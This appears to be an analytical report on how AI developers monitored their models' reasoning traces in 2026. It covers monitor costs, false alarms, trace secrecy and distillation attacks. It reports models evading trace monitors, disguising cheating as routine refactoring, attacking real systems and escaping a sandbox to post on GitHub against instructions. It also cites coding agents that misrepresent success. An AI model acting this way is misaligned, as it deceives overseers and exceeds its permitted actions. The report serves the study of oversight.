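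The later score for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. Forkast, a technology news site, reports 60.9% for Astra, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for traces of matched length, which matters because models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer, and Astra tends to write much less. The earlier range comes from tests without that matching, so it may not be comparable, and the rise from Sol to Astra is the more reliable sign of change.

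Writing in lowercase is different from hiding misbehaviour, and OpenAI treats the lowercase test only as an early warning. But Astra also did well in a test closer to the real danger. When OpenAI prompted it to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the trace caught less than 11% of its misbehaviour, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evasion in some tests. He accepts that monitors that see both the trace and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doesn't expect this to last.

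Astra's traces are also less useful because it can do more without them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post that draws on AISI's measurements, reports that without a written trace Astra gets half the answers right on maths tasks that would take a person up to about 30 minutes. That is almost eight times as long as the nearest competitor manages. Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring was strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Half an hour of a person's work is enough to do a good deal of harm, so monitoring Astra's traces now protects against less than it would if Astra had to reason in writing for such tasks.

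Access to the actions doesn't fully make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports that Astra had "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol for most output lengths. "Full-context" presumably means the monitor saw everything.

### Could people do better?

People can't read this much text. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it used software to look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude. A person who spent ten minutes on each of those, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 770 years. UK AISI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it uses a model that reads both reasoning and actions to find cheating in its own cybersecurity tests.

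However, even a big search can miss incidents if its first stage leaves out the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's original search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked some of the evaluations with internet access, so Claude never reviewed them.

A model doesn't get tired and can apply the same instructions to every transcript, but it also repeats any mistake in those instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, another LessWrong post, illustrates the work needed to avoid this. It describes testing the instructions on 100 random runs, reading the cases flagged as severe, rewriting the instructions several times, and comparing the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. A company needs people for that kind of checking even if a model reads everything else.

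Human readers can also believe a good excuse. In July Anthropic announced that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. Its staff had more time than an automatic monitor and knew that the targets were real, but they initially accepted the model's account of its beliefs. Afterwards, they could doubt that account and design experiments to test it.

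### Should a model watch its own kind?

Models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may also share blind spots. If one model has learned to accept a certain excuse, a closely related model may accept it too, so using three related models instead of one may not help much. All three OpenAI models in Li and colleagues' jury accepted the same false security analysis. AISI warns about such correlated failures, and one could have occurred in its own simulation, where one version of Astra judged another.

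The resemblance can't be the whole explanation in that case, because GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise most of the violations, catching 81% from the actions alone. If the resemblance did matter, it probably made the monitor more receptive to the similar model's reasoning. AISI could test this by giving the same records and traces to another developer's model. But OpenAI had asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models for the time being, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

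OpenAI's own tests leave the same question open, because Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors. They acknowledge that the OpenAI models they monitored may have scored higher because they express themselves in ways similar to the monitors. Relative to the length of their reasoning traces, o3-mini and GPT-5 were the easiest to monitor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest. A Claude monitor might have ranked the models differently.

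Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made one argument in 2025 for using a closely related model as the monitor. They suggested that training might eventually turn traces into a private language that people and other models can't interpret, but that another copy of the same model might still be able to. They added that someone would then have to rule out collusion between the copies. That would be difficult, because people could hardly check the messages between them.

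In OpenAI's tests, larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, and a developer's most capable model is usually its latest. An older model is less likely to share the latest model's faults, but it may miss the subtler ones.

Using another developer's model avoids some of this. The LessWrong post used Anthropic's Opus 5 to judge the transcripts, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to argue as strongly as possible that each severe verdict was wrong. This is good at removing false alarms, but it can't catch violations that Opus 5 missed, because Sol looked only at the cases Opus 5 had flagged as severe. A company worried about shared blind spots would also need the second model to read a sample of the cleared transcripts.

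### Admissions and excuses

A reasoning trace is most useful when it contains something that counts against the agent, such as the invoice agent's remark that changing the expected figure was the quickest option. The monitor can give such a remark a lot of weight, because agents rarely have a reason to write a false confession.

The monitor should give much less weight to an excuse. If the agent writes instead that the accounts department has adopted a new rounding rule, the monitor has only learned what to check. The rule might be in the user's instructions or the company's documents. If the monitor can't find it, the agent's statement shouldn't make the edit look any safer.

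A company could use two monitors, only one of which sees the trace, and investigate when either raises an alarm. Guan and colleagues suggested studying such combinations. In the 2025 training run, the pair would have made little difference, because the monitor without the trace caught hardly anything that the other missed. In AISI's simulation, the pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations instead of 51%. With Mythos 5, the pair would have flagged at least half of the actions. The company would have to pay for two readings and deal with more false alarms.

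Two monitors still wouldn't be enough when the actions look ordinary and the reasoning trace omits or misrepresents what the agent is doing. In those cases a company needs records the agent didn't write, such as a network log of Mythos 5's connection to the real PyPI.

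## What does monitoring cost?

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Monitoring also causes delays and takes engineering work and people's time, but developers have published very few figures on these. People's time is probably the hardest to reduce, because even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms for people to review. But the worst failures of 2026 seem to have had more to do with unfinished engineering and low priority than with the resources monitoring requires.

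### Computing

thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate, along with the company's warning that the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The number is easy to misread. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, took it to mean a fifth of all the inference OpenAI runs for research. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it is a surcharge on the inference OpenAI monitors, not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the surcharge would add about 10% to the total.

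A monitor can read a long transcript fairly cheaply because a model takes in many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Suppose writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens then costs as much as reading 100,000. A monitor of the same size that reads those 20,000 tokens and writes a verdict of 200 costs as much as reading 21,000, or about a fifth of the agent's cost. (This leaves out the files and tool results that both models have to read.)

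Frequent checks make monitoring more expensive. If a monitor reviews a session at ten evenly spaced points and starts from the beginning each time, it reads five and a half times as much text as in a single review at the end. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the expense. So can reading only the newest part, but the monitor may then miss a violation that is only recognizable in context. OpenAI's planned checks every 30 minutes could therefore cost more than its August estimate suggests.

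Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that month that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and alignment research. He didn't say how much, or what work it was taken from. Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a figure comparable to OpenAI's 20%.

Investigating an incident costs far more per transcript than routine monitoring. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. Hall and Thompson (2026) write in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators repeatedly had to ask for a higher usage limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the agents' message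 board added 1.2 million file fragments.

If all the money had been spent on the transcripts, it would have come to about $300 per transcript. No company could spend that much on every session its agents run. Human reviewers would still have cost much more, since one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each.

### Delay

If a monitor must approve an agent's actions before they run, the agent has to wait. In a hypothetical session with 200 tool calls, a five-second check before each call would add almost 17 minutes. If only the ten calls that could delete data or send it outside the company had to wait, the delay would fall to 50 seconds, but the invoice agent's edit to a test file would probably go ahead without a check.

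OpenAI has mostly avoided this delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor works. An earlier version of its monitor for internal coding agents, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Activation probes can also run with little delay, because they use numbers the model already computes. OpenAI runs them on every token the model writes.

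Developers don't seem to have published measurements of how much an approval step would slow their own agents, so it's hard to tell whether they avoid such checks because of the waiting time or the false alarms. A false alarm can cause a much longer delay than the check itself. Since August, OpenAI has expected its teams to pause any activity they can't quickly clear after a severe alert, so a mistaken alert could leave an expensive training run idle.

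A company also has to decide what its agents should do when the monitor fails. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon asked whether people would accept monitoring that fails closed, meaning the agents stop whenever the monitor does. A monitor that runs 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If it fails closed, the company goes without its agents' work for that time; otherwise the agents run unmonitored, possibly without anyone noticing.

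### Engineering

Developers store transcripts in different systems and run agents through many kinds of software. Engineers have to connect the monitor to each one and check that it keeps receiving data. No developer appears to have published how many engineers do this or how long it takes.

The clearest sign that monitoring slows development is the work OpenAI paused. In the summer of 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models for two weeks to strengthen the training environments and expand monitoring. A significant number of Astra's workloads stayed paused afterwards because they didn't meet the new security requirements, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring caused only part of this delay, since OpenAI was also improving containment and gathering evidence that the models were aligned. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its safety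 requirements were slowing releases.

Connecting each workload to a monitor as engineers built it would probably have been cheaper, because the company would have done the same engineering without having to stop so much training at once.

### Ten serious cases in a million

People have to deal with a monitor's alerts, and this work can grow quickly. In an invented example, a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, ten of which contain a serious violation. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other transcripts, so each day people have to deal with about 1,000 false alerts and nine real ones.

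The monitor then raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. If a person spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 168 hours, so the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine violations, even with a model doing all the first reading.

Now the company adds a second AI model that investigates each alert. If this model keeps all nine true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, 59 alerts remain. Reading them takes about 10 hours.

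The next table shows how the work changes with the monitor's false-positive rate. Everything else stays the same.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Hours of reading | Hours with the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 1,668 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 168 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The reading time depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. A perfect monitor would catch all ten violations instead of nine, adding only one true alert, which takes ten minutes to read. But if the company could catch the tenth violation only by lowering the monitor's threshold for raising an alert, and this raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, finding it would take another 1,500 hours of reading a day, or 75 with the second stage.

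Ten minutes per alert is also optimistic. A person can't read a whole 20,000-token trace in that time, so the monitor has to point to the important passage and explain what is wrong with it. If each alert took an hour, the single-stage system would need 126 people.

Roon warns that reviewers get tired of reading false or minor alerts and stop looking. In the single-stage example, a person who reads 48 alerts a day would see a real violation about once every two or three days. With the second stage, roughly one alert in seven would be real, so the reviewer would have much more reason to take each one seriously.

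Little has been published on real false-alarm rates. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking (cheating to get credit for a task). The models also raised three false alarms for every two real catches. That ratio is far better than the one in the invented example, probably because cheating was much more common in the logs they read. If the same models read a million transcripts with only ten violations, nearly all of their alerts would be false.

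Even a monitor with no false alarms could create too much work for reviewers if violations were common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in about as many. At that rate, a million transcripts would contain about 20,000 severe cases of misrepresented success, and reading those cases would take people more than 3,300 hours. A company with that many cases would probably let software handle most of them and keep its reviewers for break-ins and data theft.

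### Why companies check in stages

A second stage can use a lot of computing per case because it handles so few. In the example, it investigates 1,009 transcripts out of a million. Even if each investigation used 100 times as much computing as a first reading, the second stage would add about 10% to the computing bill. It would also save 158 hours of human reading a day.

A company can also save computing by running probes before the first model. Suppose the probes flag 5% of transcripts and the company adds a random 5% of the rest, as OpenAI does for some traffic. The first model then reads just under 10% of all transcripts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published designs of this kind, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, but these are meant to detect misuse by users and don't address whether a model might learn to evade the probes.

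Every stage can also miss real violations. If the second model in the example dismissed one real violation in ten, the system would catch 81% of violations instead of 90%. The company wouldn't notice unless someone regularly read a sample of the dismissed alerts, which would use up some of the time saved.

Random sampling reduces both computing and human reading, but it reduces the number of rare violations caught in the same proportion. If the company in the example sampled one transcript in ten, people would need to read for only about 17 hours without the second stage, but they would catch fewer than one of the ten violations on an average day. Sampling works much better for common problems. At Transluce's rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 sessions should contain about 20 severe cases of misrepresented success, enough to estimate roughly how often they happen.

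For rare violations, it makes more sense to choose the transcripts most likely to contain them. OpenAI's LASER method finds useful conversations for safety evaluations by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models, so the more expensive models don't have to read everything. A company would still want to sample some transcripts at random, as OpenAI does alongside its probes.

### Paying for readable reasoning

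All these calculations depend on the monitor getting something useful from the reasoning trace. Keeping traces useful may require more computing. Guan and colleagues found that a company could replace a model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model could roughly match the larger one's capability and was easier to monitor, but needed more computing overall. They call this extra computing, together with any small loss of capability, a "monitorability tax".

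A smaller model can cost more to run than a larger one if it writes more tokens, because the computing needed to write text is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens. For example, if a model were a quarter of the size of another but wrote six times as many tokens, it would need one and a half times as much computing.

The monitor also has more to read. Suppose the original agent used 100 units of computing and its monitor used 20. The smaller agent would use 150, and if the monitor's computing rose in proportion to the length of the text, the monitor would use 120. The total would rise from 120 units to 270, and a company that counted only the agent's computing would miss 100 of the 150 added units.

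Companies can make this trade mainly on problems where a large model would otherwise do little thinking. If a problem already takes the most capable model a long time, there may be no smaller model that can solve it, however long it thinks. These problems are also some of the ones for which companies most want a readable trace.

Guan and colleagues also tested letting the monitor think for longer. A weak monitor got better at checking a strong agent, and the improvement was steeper when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. So a company gets more from its spending on monitoring when that reasoning is readable, and if it loses readable reasoning, it may have to spend more and still catch less.

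Companies also have a strong financial incentive to keep reasoning short, because every token a model doesn't write saves money on computing. Guan and colleagues mention that developers may penalise long reasoning during training, which could make traces shorter and less informative. Astra's traces are already much shorter than Sol's, which reduces the cost of running Astra but leaves a monitor with less to read.

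### Does cost explain the gaps?

Cost is a weak explanation for why OpenAI's monitors were off during the July evaluations. The company already had monitors that could read traces, and an extra 20% or so on the cost of one set of evaluations would have been small compared with its spending on training. OpenAI says it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training because it considered them the riskiest. Within weeks of discovering the attack, it required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, which suggests it could have afforded to earlier.

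The attack may have made OpenAI willing to accept a monitoring cost it had previously thought too high, so cost may still have played a part. But in that case the decision depended on how risky OpenAI thought an evaluation was, and it misjudged that risk.

thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, argues that both OpenAI and Anthropic failed in infrastructure and supervision, although he considers the models' misalignment the more important failure. He says that both companies left models with lowered safeguards "totally unsupervised". This is too strong for Anthropic, which did read a small sample of the traffic. He is right, though, that a hacking test with lowered safeguards is an obvious place to begin monitoring.

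The cost of computing better explains why Anthropic only samples ordinary traffic. Moving from 0.2% to full coverage would mean reading 500 times as many transcripts. If OpenAI's 20% surcharge applied to Anthropic too, monitoring would add 20% to the computing cost of this traffic, up from 0.04%. A company could reasonably hesitate to spend that much on monitoring work it considers low-risk.

Monitoring the cybersecurity evaluations would have cost much less. In its wider search after the break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review about 65 times as many transcripts as its first search covered. Since Anthropic could afford that review, it could almost certainly have afforded to monitor the original runs. It would have had to recognise them as high-risk and separate them from ordinary traffic, which depends on priorities and engineering.

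Several other gaps took little effort to find or fix, such as the software error that Anthropic repaired within a day after METR found it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessments inside a company take up staff time and can displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a designated contact person to reduce this burden. But METR's assessment at Anthropic needed only one researcher for three weeks, and Anthropic could probably have spared an employee of its own for that long.

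OpenAI's limits on alerts are harder to blame on neglect, because even a small false-positive rate can overwhelm a team. But automated investigation should already remove many false alarms from internal Codex traffic, and OpenAI still doesn't send alerts about that traffic. Either too many false alarms remain or the company doesn't think the cases are urgent enough to interrupt someone. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many Codex cases remain after investigation and how many of those are real.

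## Why are traces kept secret, and what does secrecy do to oversight?

Developers withhold raw reasoning traces mainly because a rival could use them to train a competing model. That is a good reason not to show them to every customer, but a weak reason to restrict an evaluator who has agreed to protect them. Some evaluators get raw traces, but developers have limited how they may analyse them and what they may publish.

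### OpenAI's decision in 2024

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes its reasons as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI also didn't want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it hadn't trained to follow its content rules.

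One reason OpenAI kept the trace secret was to keep it useful for monitoring, which meant not training it to be acceptable to readers. A trace left alone in this way may be offensive or dangerous, and OpenAI would have been tempted to clean it up if it had shown it to users.

Willison, who builds software on such models, was "not at all happy" with the decision. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had invested in.

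Competition soon pushed companies towards openness for a while. Asimov's Addendum says DeepSeek's decision to show R1's full reasoning was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to show more of theirs. The change didn't last at Anthropic, which has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Asimov's Addendum listed Anthropic as showing the full trace, perhaps because it was describing an older model.

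### What a rival can learn from a trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models but object when someone else does it without permission. Traces are especially valuable for distillation because they contain steps that the answer leaves out.

OpenAI now presents unauthorised distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It argues that a student model could learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards, and then help with a cyberattack that the teacher would have refused to support. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it may still be right.

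People try to get at the traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their own reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for taking part in distillation campaigns, and attributes some attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

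On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's defences, which include training the models to resist extraction. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes two others. Classifiers look for leaked reasoning in what a model sends to outside tools, and if a caller edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it.

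OpenAI tested the new defences with automated attacks from six models, which adapted to the system's responses. The first two columns of figures in the table show the results. The last two give estimates of how many attempts an attacker would need to collect 10,000 traces, roughly the number of transcripts that Anthropic considers enough for a distillation attack to succeed.

| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts needed before | Attempts needed now |
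|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% | About 18,500 | 5 million |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 44,000 | 1.1 million |

The estimates assume that each success produces one complete trace. Even now, an attacker with 20,000 accounts would need only about 55 attempts from each account to reach 1.1 million. OpenAI therefore still has to find and close the accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI also shares signs of these campaigns with other developers.

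It is less clear how much a rival loses without the raw traces. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other received the summaries that ordinary users see. After the students learned to imitate the teacher, the one with the exact reasoning usually did better. But after further training by reinforcement learning, OKdiario reports, it was ahead only when both could use the most computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better.

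So hiding the trace doesn't stop a rival from learning a lot. *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn't Stop Distillation Attacks* (Smirnov, 2026) makes the same point in its title. The remaining advantage could still matter, because someone building a model for serious cyberattacks would probably give it as much computing power as they could afford.

Anthropic's results are somewhat more favourable to secrecy. The company trained models on transcripts from its public service to measure the effect of its defences. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic said the defences were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. It also expects that making a model harder to copy through its outputs will make stealing the model itself more attractive.

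thezvi, who criticises much of OpenAI's safety work, welcomed its stronger protection against distillation. O'Shei objects on behalf of customers. They pay for the reasoning tokens, he argues, and the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run for longer. OpenAI's own monitor partly answers this by reading the trace for the customer, but it doesn't cover every request and might not care about an edited invoice test.

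These are weak reasons to withhold traces from evaluators. METR doesn't sell a competing model, and OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces after the July attack. An evaluator could still leak traces or lose them to a hacker, but a developer can reasonably insist on secure storage instead of withholding them.

### Unsafe and private text

A trace can contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. A model asked how to make a poison might write out part of the method while deciding to refuse. If the user could read the trace, the refusal would achieve little. This is a good reason to filter what the public sees, for example by showing a summary instead of the trace.

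The safety argument for hiding reasoning is weak when applied to an evaluator whose job is to test for dangerous abilities. Britain's AISI, for example, has tested Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. Hiding the model's reasoning from the institute for safety would be pointless if the institute could still see the model's most dangerous answers.

Whether sharing a trace exposes private information depends on whose information it contains and who sees it. If the invoice agent repeats the accounting company's confidential instructions, showing them to the company reveals nothing new, but showing them to its clients might. Evaluations mostly use invented tasks, so their traces should contain little private information. Transcripts of real work can contain more, and those from the July attack involved working credentials for Hugging Face's systems. A developer can remove passwords and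 names from such a transcript before sharing it and leave the reasoning around them.

### The pressure to tidy up

The remaining reason for secrecy is that it may keep traces reliable as evidence. If customers and journalists could read every trace, a developer would be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable ones. OpenAI found that such training can teach a model to hide its intent.

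This is the best safety argument against showing raw traces to the public. But it depends on what developers would be tempted to do, and they could decide not to do it. They can also have a separate model write a presentable summary for users, without changing how the main model reasons. And secrecy alone doesn't protect traces from training. Training affected the traces of Claude Mythos Preview by accident, without any public pressure.

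Evaluators add little to the pressure by reading traces in private, and more by publishing embarrassing passages. That might be part of the reason OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning METR could quote. But when METR and the company disagree about why an agent acted, as they did about the attack on Hugging Face, readers need to see some of the agent's own words to judge who is right.

The new defences against distillation might also affect the traces. OpenAI is training its models not to reveal their reasoning to users who try to extract it. A model trained to keep its reasoning out of its answers might also learn, to some extent, to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reveals its reasoning far less often than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests is also better at evading monitors that read the trace. The timing doesn't show that one change caused the other. OpenAI could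 find out by measuring monitorability just before and just after this part of the training.

### OpenAI's condition for the UK institute

The clearest case of secrecy hindering an evaluator is OpenAI's temporary request that AISI process full traces only with OpenAI's models. According to Exame, the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Exame doesn't give OpenAI's reason, but the most likely one is concern about distillation. If AISI had used Claude or Gemini to read the traces, it would have sent OpenAI's raw reasoning to a competitor's servers. OpenAI could reasonably want to prevent that, but the condition was broader than necessary. AISI could have run another company's open-weight model on its own machines without sending the text to any competitor. That model might have been weaker than OpenAI's best, but it would have given the institute a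 second assessment from a model OpenAI didn't build.

Without that second opinion, AISI couldn't tell whether another developer's monitor would also have missed more of Astra's violations when reading the full trace.

The problem with comparisons would grow if other developers copied OpenAI. If AISI tested two developers' agents using each developer's own monitor, and one monitor caught 80% of violations while the other caught 60%, AISI couldn't tell whether the second developer's agents were harder to monitor or its monitor was worse. To find out, it would have to use the same monitor on both, which would mean sending at least one developer's traces to another company's model. If every developer refused this, AISI couldn't make the comparison with full traces.

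Using the tested company's model as the monitor could also show the company what AISI looks for. If AISI can't run the model on its own machines, its instructions to the monitor pass through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could read them unless their agreement prevents it. That could weaken later tests even if nobody at OpenAI meant to cheat, because the company would know which behaviour to work on.

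Access to raw traces is of limited use to an evaluator who has too little time to study them. Lack of time had also limited AISI's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. So AISI could report that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether it did so.

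### What companies remove from published reviews

OpenAI and Anthropic could both remove whatever they considered confidential from METR's reviews before publication, according to Diario TI. The published reviews still include some criticism, including the gap in OpenAI's Codex monitoring and METR's opinion that Anthropic's low risk was due more to its models' limits than to its safeguards. But readers of the public versions can't tell whether either company removed more serious criticism.

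Anthropic made a similar choice in its August Risk Report. In the public version, it says that its monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and has weaknesses. It put the details only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search engines and training data. The blog rud.is calls this reasonable, but still a loss of transparency.

The security argument for such redactions is strong. As with any security system, publishing a weakness could help a hacker or a dishonest employee. Here it could also help the models, because an agent with internet access might find the description and a future model might learn it in training.

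An experiment in OpenAI's system card shows why that is a serious concern. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that it was being monitored and what the monitor could see. The message didn't ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, still caught them all. If a short message about a monitor's limits can have this effect, a detailed description of its faults could be worse.

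Security researchers who find a fault in ordinary software usually report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. The same approach would eventually let outsiders read about most weaknesses in AI monitoring. But it suits AI less well, because a published description can remain in training data for years, and a later monitor may have a similar fault even after the company has fixed the first one. This is a reason to keep some technical details secret indefinitely.

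That argument for secrecy doesn't cover how much traffic a fault affected, how long it lasted or whether the company has fixed it. A model can't do much with the fact that a tenth of some traffic went unread between May and July. Anthropic published its sampling rates, which are unflattering and useful to outsiders, so it evidently thinks a company can release such figures safely.

Some of the report's other redactions are harder to work with. It lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft, but removes the caveats on six of them without identifying which. A reader can tell only that any given control probably has a weakness. Naming the six would help outsiders, but it would also show a thief where to start, so Anthropic may be right not to name them.

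An evaluator can't work from the public version of such a report. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 found several weaknesses that the company didn't know about and would not have discovered by keeping faults secret. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### What a summary can tell its reader

Most customers and some researchers see only summaries, not raw traces, and sometimes the summaries are missing too. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use summaries to monitor its cyber evaluations, and warned that such gaps could undermine the plan if they also occurred in normal use.

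When a step has no summary, Astra may have written little or no reasoning before acting, or it may have written reasoning that the customer can't see. The customer can check the count of reasoning tokens, where zero probably means that Astra wrote nothing and 3,000 means that it wrote several pages. In a session of 200 steps, the step that matters could easily be one without a summary.

A summary may contain mistakes as well as omissions. AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable, but that it was compressed and had more phrases of unclear meaning than earlier models' reasoning. A summariser may misinterpret such a phrase when putting it into plain English, and someone who reads only the summary won't see that the original was unclear.

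An accurate summary of a trace can still mislead if the trace itself is misleading. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its cheating as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often admitted that it was getting around a restriction. An accurate summary of Astra's reasoning would also describe the cheating as ordinary reorganisation.

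In another test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote in its reasoning about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer. Even an accurate summary of that reasoning would not show the reader how Astra reached the answer.

Anthropic now also paraphrases some of the text its models produce outside their reasoning traces. Between tool calls, agents often write a few sentences that the customer can read. When Claude Fable 5 writes a passage of 50 to 500 tokens there, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, replaces it with a shorter paraphrase, to make the text less useful for distillation. If the invoice agent were running on Fable 5 and admitted in such a passage that it hadn't fixed the rounding, the accounting company would see the admission only if Haiku's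 paraphrase kept it.

OpenAI's experiment with the two students compared summaries with raw traces only as training material. It suggests that raw traces contain something useful that summaries lack, at least for a student that only learns to imitate. It doesn't show whether the lost material would matter to a monitor. A summary could include everything a student needs to learn about repairing a program and still omit the model's reason for faking the repair. OpenAI could measure that loss by giving the same monitor raw traces in one run and summaries in another, using transcripts with known violations. It already has suitable transcripts from its monitorability tests.

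A customer can learn more from what a summary of an agent's reasoning includes than from what it leaves out. If the summary shows that an accounting company's agent considered changing the expected figure instead of correcting the calculation, the company should look at the edit. The summariser could have made a mistake, but checking one edit takes little effort. If the summary mentions only a rounding discrepancy, the company shouldn't take this as a sign that the agent was honest.

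Summaries also make it hard for researchers to measure how common something is. If they search 10,000 summaries for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, and find 300, the true number could be much higher, because a summariser may omit such remarks as irrelevant. They can't correct for this without raw traces for at least some of the same sessions. Comparing two models is no more reliable, since one model's summaries may leave out more.

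## What does a company gain or lose by looking?

A company that watches its models closely can stop them from leaking its secrets, find faults before its customers do, and gather the evidence it needs to restart work it has paused. It may also find a reason to delay a product, or create a record that others can use against it in court. OpenAI experienced nearly all of this in 2026. Its conduct doesn't fit the claim that AI companies simply prefer not to know, but it added most of its new monitoring after a failure had become public.

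### The model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered.

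In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a good method, which OpenAI had told it to post only on Slack. But under the contest's rules, entrants are asked to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, escaped and posted the method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

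OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, because the contest involves such a small model. But the same behaviour could give away a valuable research result, so OpenAI has a selfish reason to watch its agents.

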